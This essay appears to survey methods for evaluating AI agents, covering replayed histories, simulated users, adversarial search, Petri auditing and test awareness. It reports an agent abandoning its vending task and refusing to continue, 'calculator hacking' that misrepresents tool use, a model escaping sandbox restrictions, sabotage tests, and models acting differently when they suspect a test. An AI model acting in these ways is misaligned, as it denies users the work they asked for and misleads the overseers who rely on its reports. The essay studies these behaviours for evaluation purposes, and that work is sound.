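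The failures usually began when an order was due. The agent assumed in the morning that the products had arrived and got an error when it tried to stock the machine, because the delivery came later in the day. It could have waited or checked again, but in its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed, declared it closed, and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. It then refused to continue for the rest of the run.

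Recovery was rare but possible. Gemini 2.0 Flash had declared its business a failure by message 245. More than 800 messages later, it reread an old email and inferred from the date that the products had arrived. It then restocked the machine and made some sales.

A single prompt could test for the original mistake by describing the morning of a delivery and asking the agent what to do next, but it couldn't show whether the agent would correct itself the same afternoon, after 800 messages or never. Most of the harm from the mistake depended on whether and when the agent corrected it.

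The breakdowns don't seem to happen because the context fills up. The software showed each agent only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached that limit around day 51, on average, and kept selling for another 51 days. Across nine models, the correlation between the day an agent reached the limit and the day its sales stopped was 0.17. In a separate comparison using GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their history did worse.

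*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, larger simulation in which each agent ran 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Four of the five agents earned less than a simple program that followed fixed rules for managing stock. An agent that made mediocre decisions from the first day would also earn less than the program, so this result alone isn't evidence that the agents deteriorated.

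## Testing one step from a recorded history

In a vending-machine run of 2,000 messages, the decisive mistake may be a single message, such as the one in which the agent declares its business closed. A defender of independent tests could argue that an evaluator doesn't need to run the other 1,999 messages live, because every run that goes wrong has a first step at which the model responded badly to the history before it. If a test set includes enough recorded histories like that one, grading the model's next step after each will reveal the mistake.

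The argument holds only if the tested model would itself reach those histories when used, and if the failure is visible in the step the evaluator grades.

### From a recording to a score

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used recorded histories to estimate how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave after release. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, followed these steps:

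1. Collect trajectories. They took real conversations between users and an earlier model, without identifying details.
2. Choose cut points. They picked user messages at random, kept each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and deleted the rest.
3. Restore the text and the environment. They gave the new model the remaining conversation, in software resembling the live product.
4. Let the model continue. It wrote one new reply.
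5. Grade the reply. A language model with fixed instructions checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or deceiving the user about the use of tools.

The researchers then ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model after its release to check the estimates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models. They made the estimates for three of the models in retrospect, but fixed the GPT-5.4 estimates before looking at the real outcomes.

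The choice of cut points determines what the score measures. Suppose an evaluator has nine conversations with one user message each and another with 91. Picking messages at random would draw 91% of the histories from the long conversation. That works for estimating the share of replies that go wrong, which Williams and colleagues wanted to estimate, but not the share of conversations that go wrong. An evaluator could also cut each trajectory just before a risky action, such as deleting a file. This would probably find more failures, but the result would no longer estimate how often they occur in use.

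When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of forbidden content that allowed a comparison, it was right 92% of the time, while OpenAI's collection of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before was right 54% of the time. This comparison doesn't show how much including history helps, because the collection also over-represents difficult requests. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

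In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates. This supports the defender's argument, at least for ordinary chat and for misbehaviour that a grader can see in one reply. Williams and colleagues still describe their method as an approximation, since it may miss how the user and the model adapt to each other.

Recorded histories also have an advantage over simulated conversations, which a model may recognise as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of trajectories from conventional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for continued recordings was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

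### Why an ideal history can mislead

Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, shows that a program can do well on the expert's recorded histories and still go wrong when it acts on its own. For example, a program might learn to steer a racing car from recordings of a skilled driver and choose the driver's action 99.9% of the time on those recordings. When it drives the car itself, it eventually makes a small mistake and drifts towards the edge of the track. The skilled driver never went there, so the program has no example to copy and is more likely to make another mistake.

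*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how much this can matter. Suppose the program's error rate on the expert's histories is ε = 0.1% and the task has T = 100 steps. If each mistake affects only its own step, mistakes spoil an average of Tε = 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 steps per run.

Now suppose that the program never recovers from its first mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sets out the calculation. A first mistake at step 1 has probability 0.001 and spoils all 100 steps. A first mistake at step 2 has probability 0.999 × 0.001 and spoils 99, and so on to the last step. The average number of spoiled steps is

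0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × 0.001 × 99 + … + 0.999⁹⁹ × 0.001 × 1 ≈ 4.9.

Ross and Bagnell's general bound covers any task in which each step costs between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

J(program) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

| Effect of a mistake | Average steps spoiled in a run of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Spoils only its own step | 0.1 |
| Spoils five steps, then the program recovers | about 0.5 |
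| Spoils every later step | about 4.9 |
| Upper limit from the general bound | 10 |

Longer runs widen the difference. Doubling the length to 200 steps doubles the number of steps lost to isolated mistakes to 0.2, but raises the number lost to unrecoverable mistakes to about 19.

Many tasks will fall far below this upper bound. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that on some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of the length. One of their examples, from Kääriäinen, resembles text generation. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence when given the correct previous item, but in use it has to rely on its own previous output. With an error rate of 0.1%, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100.

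An evaluator who splits flawless transcripts into single-step tests can make the same error. In the case without recovery, the program would score 99.9% on the expert's histories but get about 4.9% of the steps in its own runs wrong. Sinha and colleagues found a similar difference between error-free and error-filled histories in language models without thinking mode. The size of the difference for a particular agent depends mainly on how often it recovers from errors, and the coding agents in Zhao and colleagues' successful runs often recovered.

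### Collecting histories from the tested model

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the program being trained create the histories. The program drives, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it reached. The researchers add these corrections to the training data, retrain the program and repeat. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert as deciding whether to agree with each action and, if not, what the program should have done instead.

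According to *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), asking the expert about the learner's own situations can reduce the growth in total loss from T²ε to Tε if mistakes are recoverable. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra loss is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own histories and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can steer the car back to the middle of the road in a few steps, u is small. If the car has gone over a cliff, u can be nearly as large as the number of steps left, so the bound can again grow with T².

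Sometimes a learner can't avoid mistakes however much it studies the expert, for example when a robot's body or sensors differ from a person's. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that such a learner needs to interact with its environment. A small language model tested on transcripts from a much more capable one is arguably in a similar position, because it will reach situations the stronger model would have avoided.

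If an evaluator collects histories from the tested model's own runs and cuts them at random steps, the failure rate multiplied by the number of steps in a run gives the expected number of failed steps per run, even when failures cluster. In the case without recovery, the score would be about 95.1%, which correctly gives 4.9 failed steps in 100.

However, the evaluator then has to run the model live to get the histories, which removes much of the saving. Recording the runs is still useful because one long run can supply many short tests. An evaluator could save the state just before an agent decides whether to delete a database, run the agent from there 200 times, and estimate the chance of a bad decision at that point far more precisely than from a single run.

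### How much borrowed histories matter

A compromise that takes fewer resources is to use histories recorded from the previous version of the model. Williams and colleagues measured the error this introduces by having GPT-5.4 continue both its own recorded conversations and GPT-5.2's. If the test environment had been perfect, using GPT-5.2's histories would have put the estimate for the worst category off by a factor of about 2.5.

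This is a fairly small error for misbehaviour that often occurs in fewer than one reply in a thousand, but the method may be less accurate for agents. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and in a chat the user writes much of the history. An agent chooses every action itself, so a small difference between two models can put them in different situations by the tenth step. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

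They also tried much older histories, from a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent conversations to 2.44 with the older ones. Some of the rise may come from changes in what people ask, not from the older models' replies. The public conversations still gave useful estimates, which matters for outside researchers who can't see a company's logs.

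Testing a model on a history it did not produce can also make it look worse than it would in its own runs. This happened with the drifted investment funds and may have happened in Anthropic's recorded conversations.

The tested model may notice that it didn't write the earlier replies. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between simple options, such as independent or blockbuster games. They then inserted text in which the model appeared to choose the option it normally rejected. When asked whether it had written the text, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on their form, and never denied writing an answer that was its own.

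The model also sometimes returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion. This happened in 28% of cases when the researchers inserted a complete earlier reply. It doesn't prove that the model recognized the insertion without saying so, because a model might reconsider an answer it disagrees with. Either way, a model that drops a harmful course of action begun by another model may look safer in a test than it would after beginning one itself.

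Anthropic expects the opposite effect, that a model will try to stay consistent with replies it reads as its own. Both effects are plausible, so an evaluator can't correct for borrowed histories by assuming they always make the test harder. Asking the model whether it wrote the replies doesn't resolve this either, because in Wang, Mahajan and colleagues' coding tests, Claude Opus 4.6 denied having produced most of its own successful runs.

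### Replaying data from a plant

Engineers used recorded histories to test control software long before language models existed. Strigini and Littlewood describe testing a new control program on sensor readings from an industrial plant that an older program already controls. The new program can run alongside the old one or receive recorded readings later. Engineers compare the two programs' outputs and investigate every difference as a possible fault.

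The method has two advantages. The readings come from real operation, so nobody has to work out an operational profile, and the old program supplies an answer to compare with each output.

Both advantages are weaker if the new program is meant to behave differently. Suppose the old program opens a cooling valve at 90 degrees and the new one opens it at 80. In the recording, the temperature keeps rising to 90 whatever the new program does. The test therefore includes readings that the new program would have prevented and omits the ones that its earlier action would have caused. The old program's output is also no longer a reliable guide to the right output. Strigini and Littlewood add that the same problem can arise with interactive software when new features change how users work.

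A recorded conversation goes out of date in the same way after the tested model's first new reply. If the old chatbot asked for an order number and the new one offers an immediate refund, the customer's recorded reply, "It's 48213," no longer makes sense. *CirrusBench* stops when the customer's next recorded message wouldn't fit, but it can't show what the customer would have said instead. Williams and colleagues avoid the problem by grading only one reply.

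Recordings can also contain too few examples of the situations that matter most. Strigini and Littlewood mention a safety system for a plant in which the conditions for an emergency shutdown have occurred only ten times. Those ten recordings are worth replaying, but they can't support a claim of high reliability. The shortage is worse for a chatbot with a new tool, because no recording shows the tool being used.

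### Rebuilding the environment

Restoring a history is easiest for a plain chatbot, whose history is all text, but even then small changes can affect the result. In Wang, Mahajan and colleagues' study, the testing software added hidden formatting tags when it reloaded GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it hadn't written those messages, and removing the tags substantially changed how often models denied writing the text.

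Restoring an agent's surroundings is harder. Saving a copy of its machine at each cut point makes it possible to restore local files, but not to restore a website that has since changed or undo a colleague's reply to an email. Timing can also matter. Strigini and Littlewood describe a simulator that runs more slowly than the real plant, so fewer messages are waiting when the control program checks for them, and the program may read a different message first.

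An imperfect test environment can distort a score more than borrowed histories do. Williams and colleagues made their largest error for GPT-5.4 when estimating the rate of "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this gap to differences between the test software and the live product, and suspect that it came from a part of the software they have since fixed.

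With agents, exact reconstruction is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. This second model could consult the original trajectory, a copy of the code from the right moment, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

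The test used recorded coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side and had to pick the real one. It mistakenly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation was made without the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it was made with all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

The result is impressive, but the sessions came from a subset for which OpenAI had the complete code, and a simulated response can look realistic and still be wrong. The original trajectory also provides less guidance for the simulation when the new model takes a very different path, which is where that model's behaviour is most unfamiliar. OpenAI also warns that when it replays incidents, the model may not repeat the original action, partly because the reconstruction is imperfect.

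### When one step is enough

Restoring a history perfectly doesn't help if a grader can't see the failure in the next step. If a chatbot reveals a bank balance without an identity check, a grader can see the failure in that one reply. A grader can also see that the eighth £50 refund is a failure, given the earlier approvals and a rule about the total. But if a chatbot becomes slightly more flattering in each of 40 replies, graders who see the whole conversation may agree that it went wrong but disagree about which reply to fail, or find no single reply bad enough to fail.

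Other steps look reasonable until later events show they were mistakes. An agent may choose a database that works well for a week and then can't handle the number of customers. The evaluator can let the agent continue before grading, but after the first new step, someone or something has to supply the user's replies and the results of the agent's actions, so the test becomes an interactive one that starts from a recorded history.

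A recorded-history test can replace a full interactive test when the evaluator wants to know how often a model takes a recognisably wrong step in situations already on record. For example, a company updating a text-only support chatbot could use last month's conversations to test whether the new version gives out balances without checking the customer's identity. It would need new recordings once that version was in use, because customers would then be responding to different replies.

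The method can't replace full runs when the result depends on what happens after the graded step, such as whether an agent recovers from a mistake or completes the job. It is also weak when a new model does something its predecessors didn't. OpenAI's earlier models gave up on the public submission when they ran into the sandbox's restrictions, so recordings of their runs would have ended before the hour in which the new model found a way out.

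## Generating linked sequences of test cases

An evaluator who has no suitable recording has to generate the later steps of a trajectory. In a linked sequence, each input after the first depends on an earlier input or on the model's reply. Some methods fix all the inputs in advance. Others adapt the inputs to the model's replies, which makes the test more realistic but harder to repeat and interpret.

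### Fixed scripts

The simplest method is to write all of the user's messages beforehand. The evaluator sends them in order, waiting for each reply but never changing the next message in response. The model's replies stay in the context, so this method can reveal mistakes that the model carries forward. Every model gets the same user messages, so a difference between two models' scores can't come from differences in those messages.

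As with a recorded conversation, a later message in a script may not fit the model's new reply. For example, a script might use "Really? I heard it was Sydney" to challenge a correct answer about Australia's capital. If the model has already answered Sydney, the message doesn't challenge its answer, so the exchange isn't a useful test.

Scripts can also go out of date. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 73 scripted challenges of this kind from MT-Bench-101, a benchmark released in February 2024. The challenges made Mistral 7B v0.3 abandon a correct answer 20.6% of the time, but worked at most 1.4% of the time on four newer models. The researchers could still make the newer models give way by using different wording. More than two thirds of the scripted challenges took one of two mild forms, roughly "But isn't it…?" and "Really? I heard…".

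Some scripts keep causing failures for longer. Huang and colleagues also tested whether models forget a preference or restriction that the user mentioned earlier, such as a shellfish allergy. Existing scripts still caused this failure in 5% to 40% of cases, depending on the model, although there were only 20 cases.

### A Markov chain over kinds of message

A Markov chain is a random process that moves between a set of states, with fixed probabilities for each move. Strigini and Littlewood suggest using one to imitate a person at a text editor, who switches between typing, searching and deleting. For a chatbot, the states could be two kinds of user message: routine ones, and pressing ones in which the user insists on something the chatbot has refused. The evaluator would then:

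1. Label each user message in a sample of real conversations as routine or pressing.
2. Count how often each kind follows each kind.
3. Draw the kind of the first message at random, then draw each later kind using the probabilities for the one before it.
4. Fill in the words, either from a stock of real messages of that kind or with a language model.

Suppose the counts show that a routine message follows a routine one with probability 0.95, and a pressing message follows a pressing one with probability 0.8. In the long run, users must start pressing as often as they stop. If s is the share of pressing turns, then

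0.05 × (1 − s) = 0.2 × s, so s = 0.2.

Pressing turns therefore make up 20% of the total. Once a user starts pressing, the spell lasts ten turns or more if the user keeps going nine times in a row, which has a probability of

0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13.

An evaluator might instead draw every turn separately, with a 20% chance of a pressing message each time. The share of pressing turns would be the same, but the probability that a spell reaches ten turns would be

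0.2⁹ ≈ 0.0000005,

or about one in two million.

| | Markov chain | Turns drawn separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of turns that are pressing | 20% | 20% |
| Average length of a pressing spell | 5 turns | 1.25 turns |
| Pressing spells per 1,000 turns | 40 | 160 |
| Spells that last ten turns or more | 13% | 0.00005% |
| Turns per spell of that length | about 190 | about 12 million |

If a chatbot gives in only after ten pressing messages in a row, the second test will almost certainly miss the problem, even though it contains the right proportion of pressing messages. Drawing whole conversations independently would not cause this failure, as long as each one followed the chain.

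Strigini and Littlewood recommend checking generated tests against the distribution they are supposed to follow. Both tests in the table would pass a check on the share of pressing turns, so the evaluator also needs to check the lengths of the spells. Even then, a good match shows only that the generator works as intended, not that real users behave that way.

In a simple chain, the next state also depends only on the current one. In this chain, a user who has pressed for twenty turns is as likely to stop as one who has pressed for two. If people rarely stop after pressing for that long, the chain will produce too few very long spells. Strigini and Littlewood suggest splitting a state according to how the process reached it. Their example is a fully pressed brake pedal, which could mean that a car is waiting at a traffic light or that its driver needs to slow down quickly. But each new state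 needs its own probabilities, which the evaluator may not have enough data to estimate.

The chain above also doesn't depend on the chatbot's replies, so the user keeps pressing just as often whether the chatbot helps or refuses. The evaluator can fix this by using one set of probabilities after a refusal and another after a helpful answer.

### Simulated users and environments

A simulated user can respond to what the tested model wrote. The evaluator gives a language model a goal, some facts and perhaps a personality. For example, it might play an impatient customer who wants to return a lamp. The simulated user reads each reply from the tested model and writes the next message, until it reaches its goal, gives up or runs out of turns. The evaluator controls the goal and the facts, but the wording and the order of the facts can vary between runs.

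An agent also needs a simulated environment to supply the results of its actions. Engineers have long tested control software this way. Strigini and Littlewood describe a missile simulator that uses the laws of physics to calculate the missile's response to each command, and adds random wind. The inputs then depend on what the new software does, unlike inputs replayed from a recording. But if the engineers have misunderstood how the missile behaves, they may build the same mistake into both the simulator and the software, and the test will never reveal it. A simulated customer and a chatbot based on the same language model could share a mistaken assumption in the same way.

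People are harder to simulate than missiles, and the direct evidence on how well language models simulate people is recent. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) says that direct comparisons of simulated and human users in interactive settings are scarce. Two studies from 2026 made such comparisons with τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests while following a company's rules.

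Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated users facing the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the customers played by general-purpose language models, up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers tended to volunteer more details, stay polite and try another approach when something went wrong instead of complaining. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

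These success rates come from an automatic check of the final database, and its results often differed from participants' judgments. Of the conversations that failed the check, participants considered 71% successful. Of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. So even if the customer were simulated accurately, the score wouldn't be a good measure of customers' satisfaction.

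The second study found that simulations both underestimated and overestimated an agent's success with real people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the language model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks varied from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how many of five simulated runs had succeeded, and had people in four countries play the customer. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

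These errors largely cancel out in the average. The six levels average 50% by design, and the agent's overall success rate with American participants was 45.2%. Even a perfect simulator would produce some of the error on the hardest tasks. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of the tasks labelled impossible probably weren't.

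The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and the simulated user was a worse substitute for the African American Vernacular English speakers. Participants in both studies were paid to play a role, so they may have been more patient than customers with their own money at stake.

Developers can try to make simulated users more realistic by training them on real conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, reports that assistants score substantially lower with these simulators, and attributes the drop to greater realism. But a lower score can also come from an incompetent simulator. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, agents did worse with four specialised user models than with people, which the researchers attributed to the models' difficulty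 in following complex role-playing instructions. One user model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

Evaluators therefore need a way to test the simulators themselves. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as changing the user's goal, stopping too early or approving broken work. Three existing methods for assessing simulators caught only five or six of the ten. None detected when the simulated user favoured a particular agent, and their combined scores were better for simulated users told to approve broken work. The researchers' own method caught all ten, but they designed it after finding these gaps, so a fairer test would use faults planted by someone else.

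Zhou, Sun and colleagues applied their method to six simulators, and none was best at all three tasks: ranking agents correctly, matching the behaviour of users as a group, and matching individual users. An evaluator may therefore need one simulator to compare two agents and another to estimate how often either one fails. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the conclusions hold.

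### Search that adapts to the model's replies

A simulated user normally tries to behave like a customer. An evaluator can instead set a program to look for messages that make the model fail. Huang and colleagues divide the methods for doing this into three families, according to what they learn from the tested model:

- Methods based on prior knowledge don't query the tested model at all. A person or a language model writes the test cases in advance, as with fixed scripts.
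- Offline methods use the model's responses to earlier queries, but get no feedback on the message they are currently writing. The researchers trained one such method on 140,000 real conversations.
- Online methods try a message, see how the model responds, and use the result to improve the next attempt.

In the researchers' own online method, a small language model writes 32 versions of the next user message. The tested model answers each one, and a grader scores the answers. Training then makes the small model more likely to write the more successful kinds of message, and the process repeats. In a two-turn version, the small model writes a second message after receiving the reply to its first.

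With a query budget of a few thousand different queries to the tested model per task, online search produced messages that made models withdraw a correct answer 45% of the time, ignore a stated preference 19% of the time and produce specified harmful text 77% of the time. These are averages over five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. In one case, the search produced a message insisting that Canada was larger than Russia. Mistral apologised and agreed, but then gave Canada's area as 9.98 million square kilometres and Russia's as 17.1 million.

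The 77% is weak evidence for failures that develop over several turns. The averages match the better of the one-turn and two-turn searches for each model, and on harmful text the one-turn search did far better on most models. The one-turn search started from an empty conversation, so a single prompt can cause the failures it found. The two-turn search averaged about 35% on that task. The other two tasks are more relevant to multi-turn failures because their messages follow earlier turns.

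None of these percentages estimates how often the models fail in use. The search program learns to write messages that cause failures, but real users mostly don't write such messages. Suppose one kind of message makes a chatbot fail half the time but appears in only one conversation in 10,000. The search's success rate might be 50%, even though that message causes a failure in only 0.005% of conversations. The success rate also tends to rise as the search program is trained for longer, which doesn't change the failure rate in use.

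The search rate is also not an upper limit on the failure rate, because users may often run into a different failure that the program never looked for. Huang and colleagues found that online search tends to settle on a single successful pattern. For Qwen3-8B, it was an accusation beginning "Wait a minute—you just said", which worked 51.6% of the time. Hundreds of successful messages may therefore all show the same weakness. To find a wider range of weaknesses, the evaluator can run several searches from different starting examples.

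### Petri and its branches

Petri, the auditing tool that Anthropic used to compare models on sycophancy, combines a simulated user with a looser kind of search. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe how the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, used it to test whether models would sabotage safety research at an AI company. The test worked as follows:

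1. The researchers described a scenario, including the research task, its purpose, whether the work might lead to the tested model's replacement, and whether a user was present.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the auditor, played the user and made up the results of tool calls.
3. The tested model, called the target, responded and acted.
4. The auditor could roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else, which it often did when the target refused or mentioned being tested.
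5. Another language model, the judge, looked for sabotage in the transcript, and people reviewed a sample of the cases it flagged.

Each rollback creates a new branch, so one scenario can have several endings. Suppose the target refuses in the first branch, mentions a possible test in the second and third, and completes the task in the fourth. The researchers would report three results for mentions of testing: 0% on the last branch, 100% for at least one branch, and 50% on average across the branches. Each suits a different question. An evaluator who wants to know whether a determined user could ever get a bad response needs the result for at least one branch. The last branch shows what the auditor could achieve after several attempts, so refusals and suspicion appear rarer there than they would in a conversation without rollbacks.

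The four branches also depend on one another, because they share a beginning and the auditor creates each new one in response to what happened in the last. The whole scenario therefore counts as one independent trial, however many branches it has.

The auditor can also distort the test by making a harmless task more worrying. It was instructed to look for misalignment, and it sometimes did this in scenarios about ordinary research. For example, it turned a project to improve a model's mathematics into one that taught models to do pupils' homework for them instead of helping them learn. The tested models sometimes refused this version, which raised the refusal rate for a task meant to be benign.

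Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. The judge flagged a few cases, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. The researchers caution that a model might commit sabotage only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught, so a model that suspects a test could pass and still commit sabotage when it doesn't suspect one.

### Whether the model recognises the test

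Souly and colleagues distinguish two kinds of clue that can reveal a test. The environment may look artificial, or the task may be one that a model would rarely see outside a test. To make the environment more realistic, they gave the target tools and standing instructions that imitated those of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Models had to pick out the simulated transcript from a pair showing ordinary coding work, one real and one simulated. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

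The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests, and the models often cited the sensitive, high-stakes situation, a clue that better tools can't remove. When not prompted to consider whether it was being tested, Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that test prompts and real ones produced distinguishable internal activity in all six models studied.

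In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. They asked each model several questions about each transcript, then used the answers to rank the transcripts from most to least test-like. A model's score is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript ranks above a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

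These scores may overstate how well a model can tell a test from real use when both involve the same kind of work. The tests included many short questions and the real transcripts many coding sessions, so a model could have done fairly well by noticing the type of work. Li and colleagues also measured recognition only when they asked the model about it. A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, and may not act differently if it does. Li and colleagues do cite evidence that recognition can affect behaviour. When researchers changed the internal activity associated with being tested, the models' safety-related behaviour changed too.

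### Tests built from incidents

Real incidents give an evaluator tasks that are certainly possible in use. Suppose an agent had really approved the eight £50 refunds described earlier, without the manager's approval that the total required. To turn this into a set of tests, the evaluator could:

1. Reconstruct the trajectory, including the rule, the customer's messages and the refund records.
2. Identify the conditions that probably mattered, such as a limit on each refund and no running total.
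3. Check that the old agent still fails in the reconstruction.
4. Keep those conditions and vary the rest, for example the amounts, the customer's tone and the number of days between requests.
5. Run the new agent many times on the original and the variations, with some variations kept out of its training.

The third step matters because the old agent might also have passed a faulty reconstruction, in which case the new agent's pass doesn't show that the failure was fixed. The last step guards against a repair that covers only the original case. If developers train the agent on the eight refunds, it may learn to stop at the eighth £50 request but still approve twenty requests for £20.

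Strigini and Littlewood argue that after a repair, the test that failed is worth repeating. But if repairs rarely introduce new faults, rerunning tests that the program had already passed gives no more assurance than running the same number of new ones. They see such reruns mainly as a check on whether the developers understood the fault. If anything changes other than the failure the developers meant to fix, they probably didn't understand it.

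Tests built from past incidents control the circumstances of a known failure well, but they misrepresent how often those circumstances occur. If the repaired agent fails 2% of the refund tests, that rate applies only to situations resembling one that went wrong before. The collection also includes only incidents that somebody noticed. It will probably include a deleted database, but it may miss a long series of slightly bad investment recommendations.

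### Turning biased results back into a rate

Evaluators often want a larger share of difficult cases than ordinary use would supply, and they can correct for the excess if they know how large it is. In an example from Strigini and Littlewood, a program fails 10% of the time on a group that makes up 1% of real inputs and never fails on anything else, so its overall failure rate is 0.1%. A thousand tests drawn in proportion to real use would include ten from that group and would have a 35% chance of showing no failures. If the tester instead runs 100 tests from the group, about ten will fail. Multiplying that 10% failure rate by the group's 1% share of real use gives the correct overall rate of 0.1%, and the result depends much less on chance.

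The same idea works for sequences. Each test run gets an importance weight,

w = P(sequence in use) / P(sequence in the test),

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose an evaluator uses the Markov chain described earlier, but raises the probability that a pressing user keeps pressing from 0.8 to 0.9, to get more long spells. In one test conversation, two routine messages come before ten pressing ones. The user kept pressing nine times, and everything else was as likely in the test as in use, so the weight is

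(0.8 / 0.9)⁹ ≈ 0.35.

Suppose ten of 1,000 test conversations fail, and all ten follow this pattern. The raw failure rate is 1%, and the weighted estimate is 10 × 0.35 / 1,000, or about 0.35%.

Reweighting can't recover sequences that the test never produced. If the evaluator draws turns separately and then reweights the results to match the chain, the weight of a ten-turn pressing spell includes a factor of (0.8 / 0.2)⁹ = 262,144. This correction is valid in theory, but most test sets would contain no such spell, and in the rare set that did, one conversation could determine the result.

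Reweighting long test conversations to match real use can give imprecise estimates even when the bias at each turn is modest. Suppose pressing messages make up 20% of turns in use and 40% in the test, with each turn drawn independently. The weights multiply from turn to turn, so a few conversations end up with most of the total weight. By a standard approximation, 1,000 weighted conversations of 20 turns give about as much information about a failure unrelated to pressure as 46 unweighted ones. At 50 turns, 1,000 weighted conversations give less information about such a failure than a single unweighted one.

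When a simulated user or a search program writes the messages, the evaluator usually can't calculate the weights, because nobody knows how likely a real user is to write a particular series of messages. The evaluator can weight broad groups instead, such as all pressing messages, but this assumes that the generated messages are as likely to cause failures as real ones in the same group. Search violates this assumption by design, because the program learns to write the most damaging messages. For example, if pressing messages make up 20% of real use and the model fails on half of the pressing messages that a search program writes, multiplying the two gives 10%, which isn't an estimate of the failure rate in real use.

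Importance weighting also relies on the model responding to a given history the same way in use as in the test. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, reweighting the inputs does not correct the resulting error.

Even when the weights are known, the evaluator has to guess which cases to oversample. Strigini and Littlewood warn that common beliefs about which parts of a program are risky have often been wrong, and that a bad guess can do more harm than good. For very reliable software that a tester expects to pass without failures, they suggest it may be best not to bias the tests.

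## From failures per step to reliability over a whole task

Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time on a single step, and a company wants to know how often it will complete a task of 100 steps. If the hazards (the chances of failing at each step, given no earlier failure) are h₁, h₂ and so on, the exact answer for n steps is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

Someone who has tested only single steps doesn't know the later hazards. The usual extrapolation assumes that they all equal the measured one, h. The chance is then (1 − h)ⁿ, which in this case is

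0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A model that gets 99% of single steps right would therefore complete 37% of whole tasks. According to Sinha and colleagues, Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model generates text one token at a time.

The same formula can support a more hopeful conclusion. Sinha and colleagues rearrange it to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

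n = ln(s) / ln(1 − h).

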